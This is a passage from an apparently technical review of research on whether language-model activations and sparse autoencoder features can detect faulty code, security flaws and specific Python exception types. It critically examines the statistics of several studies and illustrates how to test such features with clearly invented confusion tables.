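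Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose its tokens more randomly, increased the F1 of the "incorrect" feature from 0.821 to 0.986. The researchers see this as evidence that the feature is robust, but they read the feature before the model chooses its first token, so temperature cannot affect the feature's value, only whether the program passes. Programs written at higher temperatures fail more often, which raises the F1 of any detector that flags nearly everything. A detector that always answered "incorrect" would score 0.986 if the model failed 97% of the tasks.

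Tahimic and Cheng also examined which output tokens each feature makes more likely. For the "incorrect" feature, six of the top ten are spellings of "none", which Python uses for a missing value. They also found foreign-language tokens and report that the feature responds to these as well as to anomalies, which they take as evidence that the autoencoder has not fully separated unrelated concepts. One of these tokens, なし, is Japanese for "none" and so fits the main group, but a Polish and an Arabic word have no obvious connection to it. These tokens show only how the feature affects the output, and example prompts would be needed to show what makes it fire. For the "correct" feature, the researchers found mainly formatting tokens, and they suggest that it responds to tidy code rather than correct code. Since the model had not yet written any code, the feature could at most be responding to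 tidiness in the prompt.

### Steering towards correct programs

To test whether the features affect the output, Tahimic and Cheng added α times a feature's direction to the residual stream. For the feature that steers towards correct programs, they chose α = 29 because it fixed the most programs in their calibration set. On the test set, steering at this strength fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The reconstructed counts are 11 fixed and 17 broken, which would reduce the number of solved tasks from 116 to 110.

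Some of the repairs were substantial. In a task to count how often each character occurs in a string, the original program only set every count to zero, while the steered program looped through the string and counted correctly. The feature's top output tokens were only spaces, tabs and comment signs, so top tokens can reveal little about what a feature does.

The researchers report that steering repaired statistically significantly more programs than no steering. This is a weak test because an unsteered model at temperature 0 always writes the same program, so its repair rate is exactly zero. Any change to the activations will alter some programs, and a few of those will happen to pass. A comparison with an arbitrary feature is more informative. In their removal experiment, described below, removing an arbitrary feature's direction fixed 5.5% of the failures, which is more than steering with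 the chosen feature fixed, although removal is a different intervention.

Tahimic and Cheng recommend steering only when the "incorrect" feature predicts a failure, to avoid changing programs that are already correct. At the published threshold this would hardly help, because the feature also predicted failure on 113 of the 116 tasks that the model solved.

Steering towards incorrect programs failed in a different way. At the best strength, α = 287, the model repeated the digit 8. The feature's top output tokens were mostly versions of "eight", so it probably relates more to that number than to errors. Even the control feature ruined the output at that strength. A high separation score on one set of tasks was evidently not enough to show that a feature represents faulty code.

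The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a layer takes from each earlier token. Steering towards correct programs raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards incorrect ones lowered it by 12.7 points. Attention to the task description fell in both cases. They conclude that success depends more on the test cases than on the description, and advise people to put concrete tests in their prompts. However, the measurement doesn't show whether the extra attention caused the repairs. Removing the test cases or the description from the prompt would test that more directly.

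### What removing a direction breaks

In the removal experiment, Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along a chosen direction *d*. For each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that lies along *d*, a row vector of length 1:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{T} d$$

Removing the direction that steers towards correct programs broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct. Removing the direction of the control feature, which did not distinguish buggy code from correct code, broke 19.0%. So the model depends heavily on the direction that steers towards correct programs.

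Removing this direction turned working programs into comments or empty strings. The comments were still relevant to the task, so the model seems to have kept some information about the task but lost the ability to write executable code. The direction may therefore be needed for writing code at all. If it represented correctness, removing it should produce complete programs with more faults, such as wrong indices or missing checks.

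The control could also be stricter, because it came from layer 1 and the chosen feature came from layer 16. A stricter control would be a layer 16 feature that fires about as often on these prompts, but equally often before successes and failures. Removing it would show how much damage comes from removing any active direction in that layer.

Removing the direction that steers towards incorrect programs fixed 2.2% of the failures, compared with 5.5% for the control. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that they did not find an effective direction for incorrect code.

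### Java functions before and after a fix

Features can respond to a particular bug only if the faulty code is in the prompt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used two versions of each Java function, one with a bug and one with the bug fixed. They tested OpenAI's early GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2B without further training.

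For each feature *j*, they calculated how much its activation changed between the two versions, averaged over *P* training pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \bigl| f_j(\text{buggy}_i) - f_j(\text{fixed}_i) \bigr|$$

They kept the features with the largest Δ and used them as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest classified each function as buggy or correct without using the other version for comparison.

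Because Δ uses absolute values, it ignores the direction of the change. If a feature rises by 1 in half of the fixes and falls by 1 in the other half, its Δ is 1, even though its average is the same in buggy and fixed code. The measure therefore selects features that are sensitive to edits, and the random forest must learn from the labels which of them, if any, indicate a bug.

The bugs came from three collections. Defects4J and GitBug-Java contain real bugs from open-source projects, while the Java version of HumanEval contains bugs that people inserted. The researchers used 80% of each collection for training and 20% for testing. The table adds the approximate number of functions in each test set and the range of accuracies possible for each F1 score if half the functions are buggy.

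| Collection | Bugs | Test functions | Model | F1 | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | 195 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 | 68–81% |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 36 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 88–90% |
| HumanEval | 162 | 65 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 | 51–75% |

Calling every function buggy gives an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, the same as the result on HumanEval. A classifier with no information about which functions are buggy could therefore get that result, but so could a better one that raises fewer false alarms. The F1 of 0.76 on Defects4J does require some information.

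The highest score, 0.89, comes from a test set of only about 36 functions and corresponds to roughly four mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for 32 correct out of 36 is about 75% to 96%. Melo and colleagues also compared layers and numbers of features, and they describe no separate data for choosing among these settings. The best of many scores on a small test set tends to be too high, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the best of twenty classifiers guessing at random would reach only about 65% accuracy.

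The researchers don't say explicitly whether they kept both versions of a function on the same side of the split. They say they split each collection at random, but their description of training on complete pairs suggests that they kept pairs together. Separating the pairs would probably have lowered the scores, because the two versions are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A classifier that had memorized the buggy version in training would tend to label the fixed version buggy too.

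Having code from the same project in both the training and test sets is more likely to have inflated the scores. Defects4J draws on only 17 projects, so most of its test functions come from projects that are also in the training set. When Melo and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, performance dropped noticeably for some combinations, though they found the transfer competitive with that of the other methods. The autoencoder features generally did better than random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers based on word counts, and better than three smaller language models trained on the same task. None of these comparisons used the original activations without the autoencoder, so they don't show whether the autoencoder itself helped.

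The paper also looks at individual features. One of its examples is a function that builds the address of a PostgreSQL database and adds a slash even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 feature was especially active where the function joins pieces of the address. The fixed version also joins these pieces, so the feature may represent joining strings rather than the mistake. Another feature, in layer 0 of Gemma 2B, is active on tokens involved in a condition. Features this early in the model can use only limited information about how the parts of a function fit together. This feature might help a random forest predict the label without representing any bug, because many fixes add or move a condition.

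Melo and colleagues caution that their results may reflect superficial patterns in the text, because autoencoders can find features that look interpretable even in untrained models. They also warn that a choice between "buggy" and "safe" may exaggerate how closely features match real bugs. They think distinguishing buffer overflows from injection flaws would be stronger evidence.

### Does a direction for one fault recognise other faulty programs?

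Pairs like those in the Java study seem ideal for finding a bug feature because most of the code stays the same. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested whether such pairs produce a better signal. They calculated a single direction at each layer from labelled examples instead of using an autoencoder, so they could study the model's signal separately from the problems of an autoencoder's dictionary.

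The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised in code. Its simplest method subtracts the average activation for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones to get a direction, much as Templeton and colleagues did for their steering baseline. A new program's correctness score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. In the main test, the researchers gave the model four candidate programs for each task, one of them correct, and checked whether the correct one scored highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The tasks came from HumanEval, which has 164 basic problems in its original Python version, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use external libraries.

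With a suitable set-up, the signal was much better than chance, but the best set-up depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, the direction picked the correct candidate in 71–77% of tasks, depending on the model, when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole program, and in 48–54% when they used only the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, with 65–75% compared with 50–64% for the average. Tahimic and Cheng used only the last token, so their features might have scored higher or lower with other ways of reading the activations.

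The directions often failed on new data. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy over all set-ups was 52% with directions from the same benchmark, 35% with directions from a version of MBPP, and 22% with directions from artificial tasks. In one set-up, the direction from artificial tasks selected the correct program only 9.5% of the time for two of the models. Chance would give about 25%, so this direction systematically favoured incorrect programs. It probably represented some other property that accompanied correctness in the artificial tasks and failure in BigCodeBench.

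To isolate the fault, the researchers made small changes to correct programs using 20 rules. The rules replaced `a + b` with `a - b`, for instance, or `==` with `!=`, or deleted a statement. They kept only the changed programs that failed the benchmark's tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. They then calculated new directions from pairs of original and changed programs:

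| Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Telling new originals from their changed versions | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Choosing among four candidates, direction from single-fault pairs | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Choosing among four candidates, direction from ordinary failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |

The directions from single-fault pairs recognised new faults of the same kind well. But on BigCodeBench they did worse than chance at choosing among independently written programs, and on HumanEval they did slightly worse than the directions from ordinary failures. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. The layer that best separated the single-fault pairs was often a poor one for BigCodeBench, and choosing the layer with BigCodeBench data instead raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even at the layer that worked best on the test data, the single-fault direction reached only 36.8%, compared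 with 61.6% for the direction from ordinary failures.

Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether the direction depended on superficial features such as variable names. They had another model rewrite the faulty programs and kept the rewrites that still failed in the same way. Adding these to the training pairs barely changed the results, which were 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval. They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different ability from judging an independent attempt.

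The damaged copies may look odd. Deleting a line from a sensible program or reversing a comparison often leaves code that nobody would write on purpose, such as a variable that is set but never used. Programs that a model writes can be wrong and still look coherent, for instance because they solve a slightly different problem. A direction for odd-looking code would then do well on the copies and poorly on the model-written candidates. The researchers accept that their changes may not resemble real mistakes, and suggest making more realistic changes.

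A feature that seems to represent a specific error needs to be tested on both near-identical pairs of code and unrelated programs. Comparing `left + rihgt` with `left + right` isolates the misspelling, but a feature that separates the two might not recognise an undefined name in a program that someone else wrote. Features found by comparing unrelated programs may reflect differences in length or style.

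### Judging code line by line

The way a model's features interact while it writes a line of code might also reveal a mistake in that line. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an output. The graphs use features from transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's MLP layers from that layer's input. MLP layers process each token separately.

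In an attribution graph, the nodes are active features, input tokens, possible output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. A connection from one node to another shows how much the first contributes to the second, with the attention weights held fixed. The researchers made a graph for each line of code that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote and kept only the most influential nodes.

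They then reduced each graph to summary statistics, including the number of active features, the share of features in each layer, the density of connections and the probability of the most likely output. A classifier based on decision trees used these statistics to predict whether the line was wrong. The statistics did not include which specific features were active, so even a perfect score would show only that the general pattern of activity differs between right and wrong lines. It would not identify a feature for any kind of bug.

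The tasks were MBPP problems in Python and their equivalents in Java and C++. For comparison, the researchers also tested several measures of the model's confidence and of how its activations change from layer to layer.

| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines labelled wrong | 18.4% | 38.3% | 33.2% |
| AUROC, same language in training and testing | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| AUROC, training on one of the other languages | 0.53–0.55 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.57–0.59 |
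| AUROC of the best comparison method | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Correct lines flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones | 78% | 80% | 81% |

These AUROCs are higher than the roughly 0.6 for Tahimic and Cheng's features, but the tasks differ. The classifier here uses information about what happens as the model writes each line, while the MBPP features were used to predict the result before any code existed. The method is still far from practical use, as the last row shows. To catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, it would also flag 78% of the correct ones. Since 18.4% of lines are wrong, only about 22% of the flagged lines would be wrong.

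The labels are another problem. He and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label wrong lines instead of running the programs. They instructed it to count every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too. A correct `return` statement can therefore be labeled wrong because of a mistake ten lines earlier, and lines near the end of a program are more likely to be labeled wrong.

To see how much line position could matter, suppose every program has ten lines and the first mistake, if there is one, is equally likely to be on any of them. With the shares of wrong lines in the table, a classifier that used only the line number would get an AUROC of 0.68 for Python, 0.74 for Java and 0.72 for C++. Only the Python result of 0.80 is clearly better. The graphs contain information about position because longer text gives them more active features and error nodes. But position probably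 isn't the whole explanation, since it should predict errors about equally well in every language, and the classifiers transferred poorly between languages.

He and colleagues interpret the transfer results more favourably. They see a sign of universal patterns in the fact that a classifier from another language still beat the model's confidence in its own output. The improvement was about 2 to 6 percentage points. For C++, the better of the two transferred classifiers scored almost the same as the best comparison method. The drop from 0.80 to 0.55 or less on Python would be hard to explain if the internal pattern of a mistake were largely independent of language.

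The paper also describes an experiment with one feature and one specific bug. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, `low` and `high`. When the middle value was too large, the program set `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the search run forever. The researchers traced the mistake to a middle-layer feature that they describe as a tendency towards "greedy matching". When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote `mid - 1` and finished a correct program.

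This experiment comes closer than the others here to finding a feature for one particular bug, but it covers only one program. The researchers don't report whether the feature is active when the model makes the same mistake elsewhere, or whether it is also active on correct searches. They also give no results for switching off other features at the same point. Removing an arbitrary direction fixed 5.5% of the failed programs in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, so one successful repair is weak evidence that this feature represents the faulty update.

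## Can a model's activations tell one type of error from another?

A classifier that uses the whole activation might recognise a `NameError` even if no single autoencoder feature represents one. That would show that the error type can be decoded from many values together, which is a weaker finding than a single feature that represents it. Most studies that compare error types test only whether the type can be decoded this way, and some only compare each type with correct code.

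### Nine probes for nine security flaws

Security researchers sort software flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of flaw. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of nine CWE types. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a public dataset that pairs vulnerable programs with secure ones. Each probe was trained on roughly 50 to 150 examples and classified a program as vulnerable or secure from the activation at the last token.

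Yu and colleagues give results by error type for two versions of the probe, one of which compresses the activation first. Elsewhere in the paper, the averages of the two sets of results appear under the opposite names, so it is unclear which set belongs to which version. The table lists both sets for the 14-billion-parameter model, along with the mean over all three models and both versions.

| Type of flaw | Main language | Accuracy, 14B model | Mean of six probes |
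|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Python | 100%, 100% | 88% |
| Command injection | Python | 90%, 90% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Python | 90%, 100% | 83% |
| Path traversal | Python | 70%, 80% | 77% |
| Use after free | C | 80%, 80% | 77% |
| Integer overflow | C | 80%, 90% | 75% |
| Out-of-bounds write | C | 70%, 80% | 72% |
| Null pointer dereference | C | 60%, 60% | 65% |
| Out-of-bounds read | C | 60%, 60% | 63% |

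Out-of-bounds reads, where a program reads past the end of its memory, and null pointer dereferences were the hardest error types. Larger models did no better on these two, and Yu and colleagues suggest that signs of these errors are harder to extract. This is plausible because an SQL injection is often visible in the line that pastes user input into a database query, while an out-of-bounds read depends on an array length that the program may have set much earlier.

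The ranking is uncertain, though. All the accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests only ten test programs per type. With six correct out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%. The flaw types also differ in programming language. The four mostly Python types average 83% and the five mostly C types 70%, so the probes may work better on Python.

A bigger limitation is that no probe had to distinguish one flaw from another. For example, the probe for out-of-bounds reads only had to separate programs with that flaw from secure ones. The table could look similar if all nine probes detected suspicious code in general, with differences that reflect how obvious each flaw is. Running each probe on programs with the other eight flaws would test whether it responds specifically to its own.

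The researchers also used the probes to steer the model while it wrote code. When the probe for one flaw signalled a risk, they added a correction for that flaw to the activation. With corrections taken from the probes, the share of secure programs from the 7B model rose from 76.8% to 84.3%. But a program counted as secure only if a code scanner found none of the main flaws in it, so the result doesn't show whether the correction for SQL injection, for example, specifically reduces SQL injections.

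### Do different flaws produce different activity?

Some flaws may produce more activity in a model than others, or activity in different layers. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, looked for such differences in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a vulnerability dataset, and had it classify each as vulnerable or safe. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and they covered nine CWE categories.

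Al Atiiq and colleagues compared the size of the activations on vulnerable and safe functions that the model had classified correctly. For out-of-bounds writes, the difference was about two standard deviations at layer 2 and then faded quickly. For double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations appeared at layer 14. The researchers suggest that the model needs its deeper layers to track the state of the memory.

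They also counted active units and found 70% more for concurrency flaws, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, than for memory flaws. But only nine functions had concurrency flaws, and function length could also explain the difference. Some counts reach about 220,000 in a single layer, although one activation in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so the counts seem to be summed over all tokens. A longer function would then get a higher count whatever its flaw.

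The other comparisons by type also rest on few examples. In one experiment, the researchers disabled parts of the model and reported percentages consistent with a sample of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, all of which the model had classified correctly. That would be about nine vulnerable functions per category on average. If the sample included every function the model classified correctly, the model recognised only 35% of the vulnerable ones. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset is too small for detailed comparisons between categories.

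Their better-supported findings concern vulnerability in general. Switching off 20 neurons in layer 7 cut the share of vulnerable functions the model recognised from 100% to 51%. The researchers chose these neurons by comparing all vulnerable functions with all safe ones, so there is no reason to expect any of them to represent a particular flaw.

They also found attention heads that focused on a few tokens in safe code but spread their attention widely in vulnerable code. They conclude that the model mainly detects safeguards, such as a check that an index is within range, and classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none. If that is right, a search for a "buffer overflow" feature might find one for range checks instead. That feature would be inactive on code with an overflow, but also on code that needs no range check, so its inactivity would not identify the flaw.

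Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a vulnerability detector around sparse autoencoders, but these differ from the autoencoders described so far because they learn from labels. The training loss has the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, plus a third for how well the features predict whether the code is vulnerable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}$$

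The third term rewards any feature that separates vulnerable code from safe code. It doesn't reward separating a buffer overflow from an injection flaw, and a single feature that responded to both would score well on it. So even a very accurate detector of this kind would provide little evidence that activations distinguish types of error.

About 220 features, less than 1% of the dictionary, were enough for the detector to reach 95% of its best performance. Some of them might respond to only one type of flaw. Shan and colleagues could have checked this with PrimeVul, one of their datasets, which labels functions by CWE type, but they break their results down by programming language rather than by flaw. Training on a separate label for each type might well produce features specific to each type, but those features would reflect the labels and would not show that an ordinary autoencoder separates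 the types without them.

### Sorting Python exceptions

In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to choose between exception types, using inputs derived from attention weights rather than activations. They ran each prompt and the program written for it through a code model, then measured how closely each attention head connected the program to the prompt.

For each head, they set the distance between two tokens to 1 − *a*, where *a* is the attention weight between them. They began with the prompt tokens already connected and added links to the program's tokens, shortest first. The main measure is the total length of the links needed to connect every program token. Suppose a program has two tokens. The first has a weight of 0.7 to the prompt, and the second has a weight of 0.6 to the first token but only 0.1 to the prompt. The links have lengths 0.3 and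 0.4, so the total is 0.7, or 0.35 per token. A higher value means the program is less closely tied to the prompt.

Together with related measures, this gives six numbers per head. CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the classifier can use 6,144 numbers for every program. It uses decision trees to combine them. The labels came from running the programs against the benchmark's tests and recording the exception.

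Across five code models, the classifiers named the right outcome 64% to 73% of the time. Voronkova and colleagues also give accuracies by type for CodeLlama-7B:

| Outcome | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| `RecursionError` | 100% |
| `IndexError` | 97.8% |
| `SyntaxError` | 93.3% |
| `ValueError` | 87.5% |
| `AssertionError` | 82.0% |
| `TypeError` | 80.6% |
| Six rare outcomes combined, including `ZeroDivisionError` | 80% |
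| `NameError` | 75.7% |

These figures don't fit the same model's overall accuracy of 66%. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies by type, weighted by how common each type is, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Perhaps the 66% also covers programs that passed their tests, and the classifier mistook many of those for failures. Or each type's figure may count every correct yes-or-no decision about that type, which would make it high for rare exceptions even if the classifier missed most of them.

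The overall accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing the mix of outcomes in the test data. In these benchmarks, an `AssertionError` usually means that the program ran but gave a wrong answer, and the researchers attribute about 78% of all failures to such logic errors. If the test data held only failed programs, always answering `AssertionError` would be right about 78% of the time, more often than any of the five classifiers. If the data also included programs that passed, the most common outcome would make up roughly 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and most of the classifiers would do better than always guessing that outcome.

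Many different faults can also end in an `AssertionError`, including a reversed comparison, a wrong formula and a misread task, whereas `ZeroDivisionError` is a specific type of fault. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell wrong answers from crashes. The paper reports three individual measures from CodeLlama-7B that separate wrong answers from other errors, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.67. These are the closest the study comes to a single unit that distinguishes errors, but the distinction is coarse and they don't make it very well. Their scores are also higher than they would be on new data, because they are the best of thousands of candidates.

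### Does the model represent the types behind a `TypeError`?

To anticipate a `TypeError`, a model needs to represent the types of the values involved. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) tested whether linear probes could find eight types in the activations of two code models, CodeLlama-7B and the smaller SantaCoder. The types were strings, booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each.

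The researchers generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with most of its name left blank. For instance, `f_a` might add 1 to a number and `f_b` might return the length of a list. If the call passes the number 30328, the function must be `f_a`. The probes' task was to predict the argument's type, the result's type or the correct function from the activation at the blank.

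In a second version, the researchers gave variables and functions misleading names, so that an integer might be called `var_str`. They report how far each probe's accuracy exceeds that of a probe trained on random labels, which scored close to chance. Adding chance back gives these approximate accuracies for probes trained and tested on the same kind of Python code:

| What the probe had to find | Chance | CodeLlama, ordinary names | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder, ordinary names | SantaCoder, misleading names |
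|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type, no annotations | 12.5% | 96.5% | 73.5% | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| Result type, with annotations | 12.5% | 95.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 80.5% |
| Result type, no annotations | 12.5% | 56.5% | 44.5% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Which function fits, no annotations | 50% | 62% | 54% | 54% | 51% |

The type of a value already in the program can nearly always be decoded from the model's activations. The type of a function's result is much harder to decode without annotations, because the model has to infer which function fits and what it returns. So the activations probably contain enough information to detect that `"a" + 1` is wrong, but may not if the string is returned by a function defined ten lines earlier.

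The types also seem to have similar directions in different programming languages. A probe trained on Python without annotations identified argument types in Java about 85% of the time for SantaCoder and about 60% for CodeLlama. A feature for type errors could therefore work across languages, as the broad error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did.

Gorgone and Carcassi also examined which types the probes confused. When names were misleading, SantaCoder's probe often classified integers as floating-point numbers, and CodeLlama's made the opposite mistake. This confusion would matter little for a `TypeError`, because Python can add an integer to a floating-point number. Strings remained comparatively easy to identify, which is useful because mixing strings with numbers often causes a `TypeError`. The probes often identified lists but were less reliable about what the lists contained, which would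 matter for an error such as summing a list of strings.

All of these programs are correct, so the experiment tests for the information behind a `TypeError`, not the error itself. A feature for the error would have to fire for any pair of incompatible types. The probes also read every number in the activation. Gorgone and Carcassi mention that linear probes can't recover features in superposition and suggest sparse autoencoders as a next step.

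### Which exceptions can models predict?

If a model can't predict an exception, one might doubt that it has a clean feature for it. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested predictions with CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The model gets a function and an input and has to give the output. The researchers altered the inputs and kept those that raised an exception as a separate test. These are the results for three commercial models from 2025:

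| Model | Right output for altered inputs that run normally | Predicts some exception when one occurs | Predicts the right exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6% | 73.2% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 50.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The models often failed to predict that an exception would occur, but when they did predict one, they named the right one at least 96% of the time. The scoring was somewhat generous, because an answer counted as right if it contained the correct exception's name or message. Even so, naming the type of exception seems easier than predicting that one will occur.

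A model can name an error's type without having a separate feature for each type. If it has detected an error in `1 / 0`, it can infer the name from the division. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet produced a specific `TypeError` when researchers amplified a broad error feature on a correct addition.

Spiess and colleagues report that performance also depends on the kind of exception. But a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the exception, because the prompt asks it to complete a statement of the form "this call equals this value", which leaves no natural place for an exception. The researchers suggest that models trained to follow instructions may invent a plausible value to fit the format, which could explain why GPT-5.2 scored so far below the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

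The study by Yu and colleagues gives a clearer example of the gap between answers and activations. When asked whether programs contained a use-after-free flaw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder almost always answered "secure", so it recognised 96% of the secure programs but only 2% of the vulnerable ones. Yet both versions of the probe classified 70% of the test programs correctly from the same model's activations. Ten programs are too few to be sure about this one flaw, but the gap also appeared in the averages across the nine types, where prompting this model was right about half the time and the probes were right 76% to 79% of the time.

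A model's failure to predict an exception is therefore weak evidence that it has no feature for that exception. The evidence would be stronger if the model failed with several prompts, including some that offer "raises an exception" as a possible answer, and a probe on its activations failed too.

### How to test a feature labelled "IndexError"

People can look for candidate features without training an autoencoder by using Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open dictionaries, including those for Gemma 2. A feature's page typically shows the texts that activate it most strongly and a short label that a language model wrote after reading such texts.

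A feature label like "IndexError" is only a hypothesis. The strongest examples might all be tracebacks, which would suggest that the feature represents error reports rather than faulty code. The feature might also fire on every kind of exception, and most strongly on `IndexError` because that type is common in the training text. The examples on the page can't show whether the label is right, because they include only texts on which the feature fires, not the errors it misses.

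A confusion table would be a much better test. The researcher collects programs that contain one known fault each, with no traceback, and adds correct programs of the same kind. The table then lists how often each feature fires on each group. Here is an invented example of a clean result for five features, with the same number of programs in every row:

| Fault in the program | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
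|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NameError` | **90%** | 3% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| `TypeError` | 2% | **85%** | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| `ZeroDivisionError` | 0% | 1% | **96%** | 0% | 0% |
| `IndexError` | 1% | 2% | 1% | **88%** | 6% |
| `KeyError` | 2% | 1% | 0% | 7% | **89%** |
| None | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The numbers in bold are each feature's recall for its own type. Precision is calculated from the columns, and for feature 1 it is 90/96, or 94%. Feature 4's precision is 88/99, or 89%, because it sometimes fires on a missing dictionary key as well as on an out-of-range list index. In real code, the last row would contain far more programs than the others, so precision would be lower.

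An unclean result, also invented, might look like this:

| Fault in the program | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D | Feature E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `NameError` | 95% | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| `TypeError` | 95% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| `ZeroDivisionError` | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| `IndexError` | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| `KeyError` | 95% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% |

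Feature A responds to errors in general. Feature C might represent a failed lookup of a variable or dictionary key, and feature D might represent access to a list or dictionary. Feature E also fires on many correct programs, so it probably responds to division itself. Only 45% of the programs on which feature B fires have a `NameError`. A test on only `NameError` programs and correct ones would have made feature B seem excellent, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 95%.

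Together, the five features still identify the type of error quite well. Besides the general feature, a `NameError` activates B and C, a `KeyError` activates C and D, and a `TypeError` activates only B. If the features fire independently within each row and the program is known to contain one of the five errors, the best guess from features B to E is right about 85% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A probe trained on these features would show that the model distinguishes the exceptions, although none of the features is specific to `NameError`.

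None of the studies described here reports such a table for single features. Gorgone and Carcassi publish confusion matrices, but for variable types in correct programs and for probes that read the whole activation. Yu and colleagues compare each flaw only with secure code, so each comparison covers just one row of the table and the last row.

The table would also need different programs from those used to find the features. Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary of 65,536 features using ten programs, five of which contain an `IndexError`. A feature that fires at random on half of all programs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on exactly those five. If every feature behaved this way, about 64 would look like perfect `IndexError` features by chance. Real features fire on far fewer programs, so accidental matches would be rarer, but searching a whole dictionary can still turn up some if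 there are only a few programs of each error type.

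## Do autoencoder features beat simpler ways of reading the same activations?

Anyone with a few hundred programs labelled by error type can train a linear probe directly on the activations, without an autoencoder. The Java study of bug detection did not compare autoencoder features with such a probe. Other researchers have made this comparison for many concepts, but few of those concepts involve code.

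### Probes on features against probes on activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as determining whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Three involve code, but they test only whether a text is C, Python or HTML, not whether it contains a fault. The task closest to detecting code errors is judging whether English sentences are grammatical.

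The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on these activations, including logistic regression, a standard linear probe. To test autoencoder features, they ran the same activations through a public autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those.

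With so many methods, some autoencoder probe would win by luck if the researchers chose the best method using the test data. They therefore chose the method with the highest AUROC on separate validation data for each task, and only then scored it on the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

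The researchers had expected features to help most when data was scarce or poor, because a classifier that starts from meaningful units should have less to learn. They tested with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and with up to half of the training labels flipped at random. Features did not improve average performance in any of these conditions, and the same was true for Llama 3.1 8B. This is discouraging for rare exceptions, which provide few examples to learn from.

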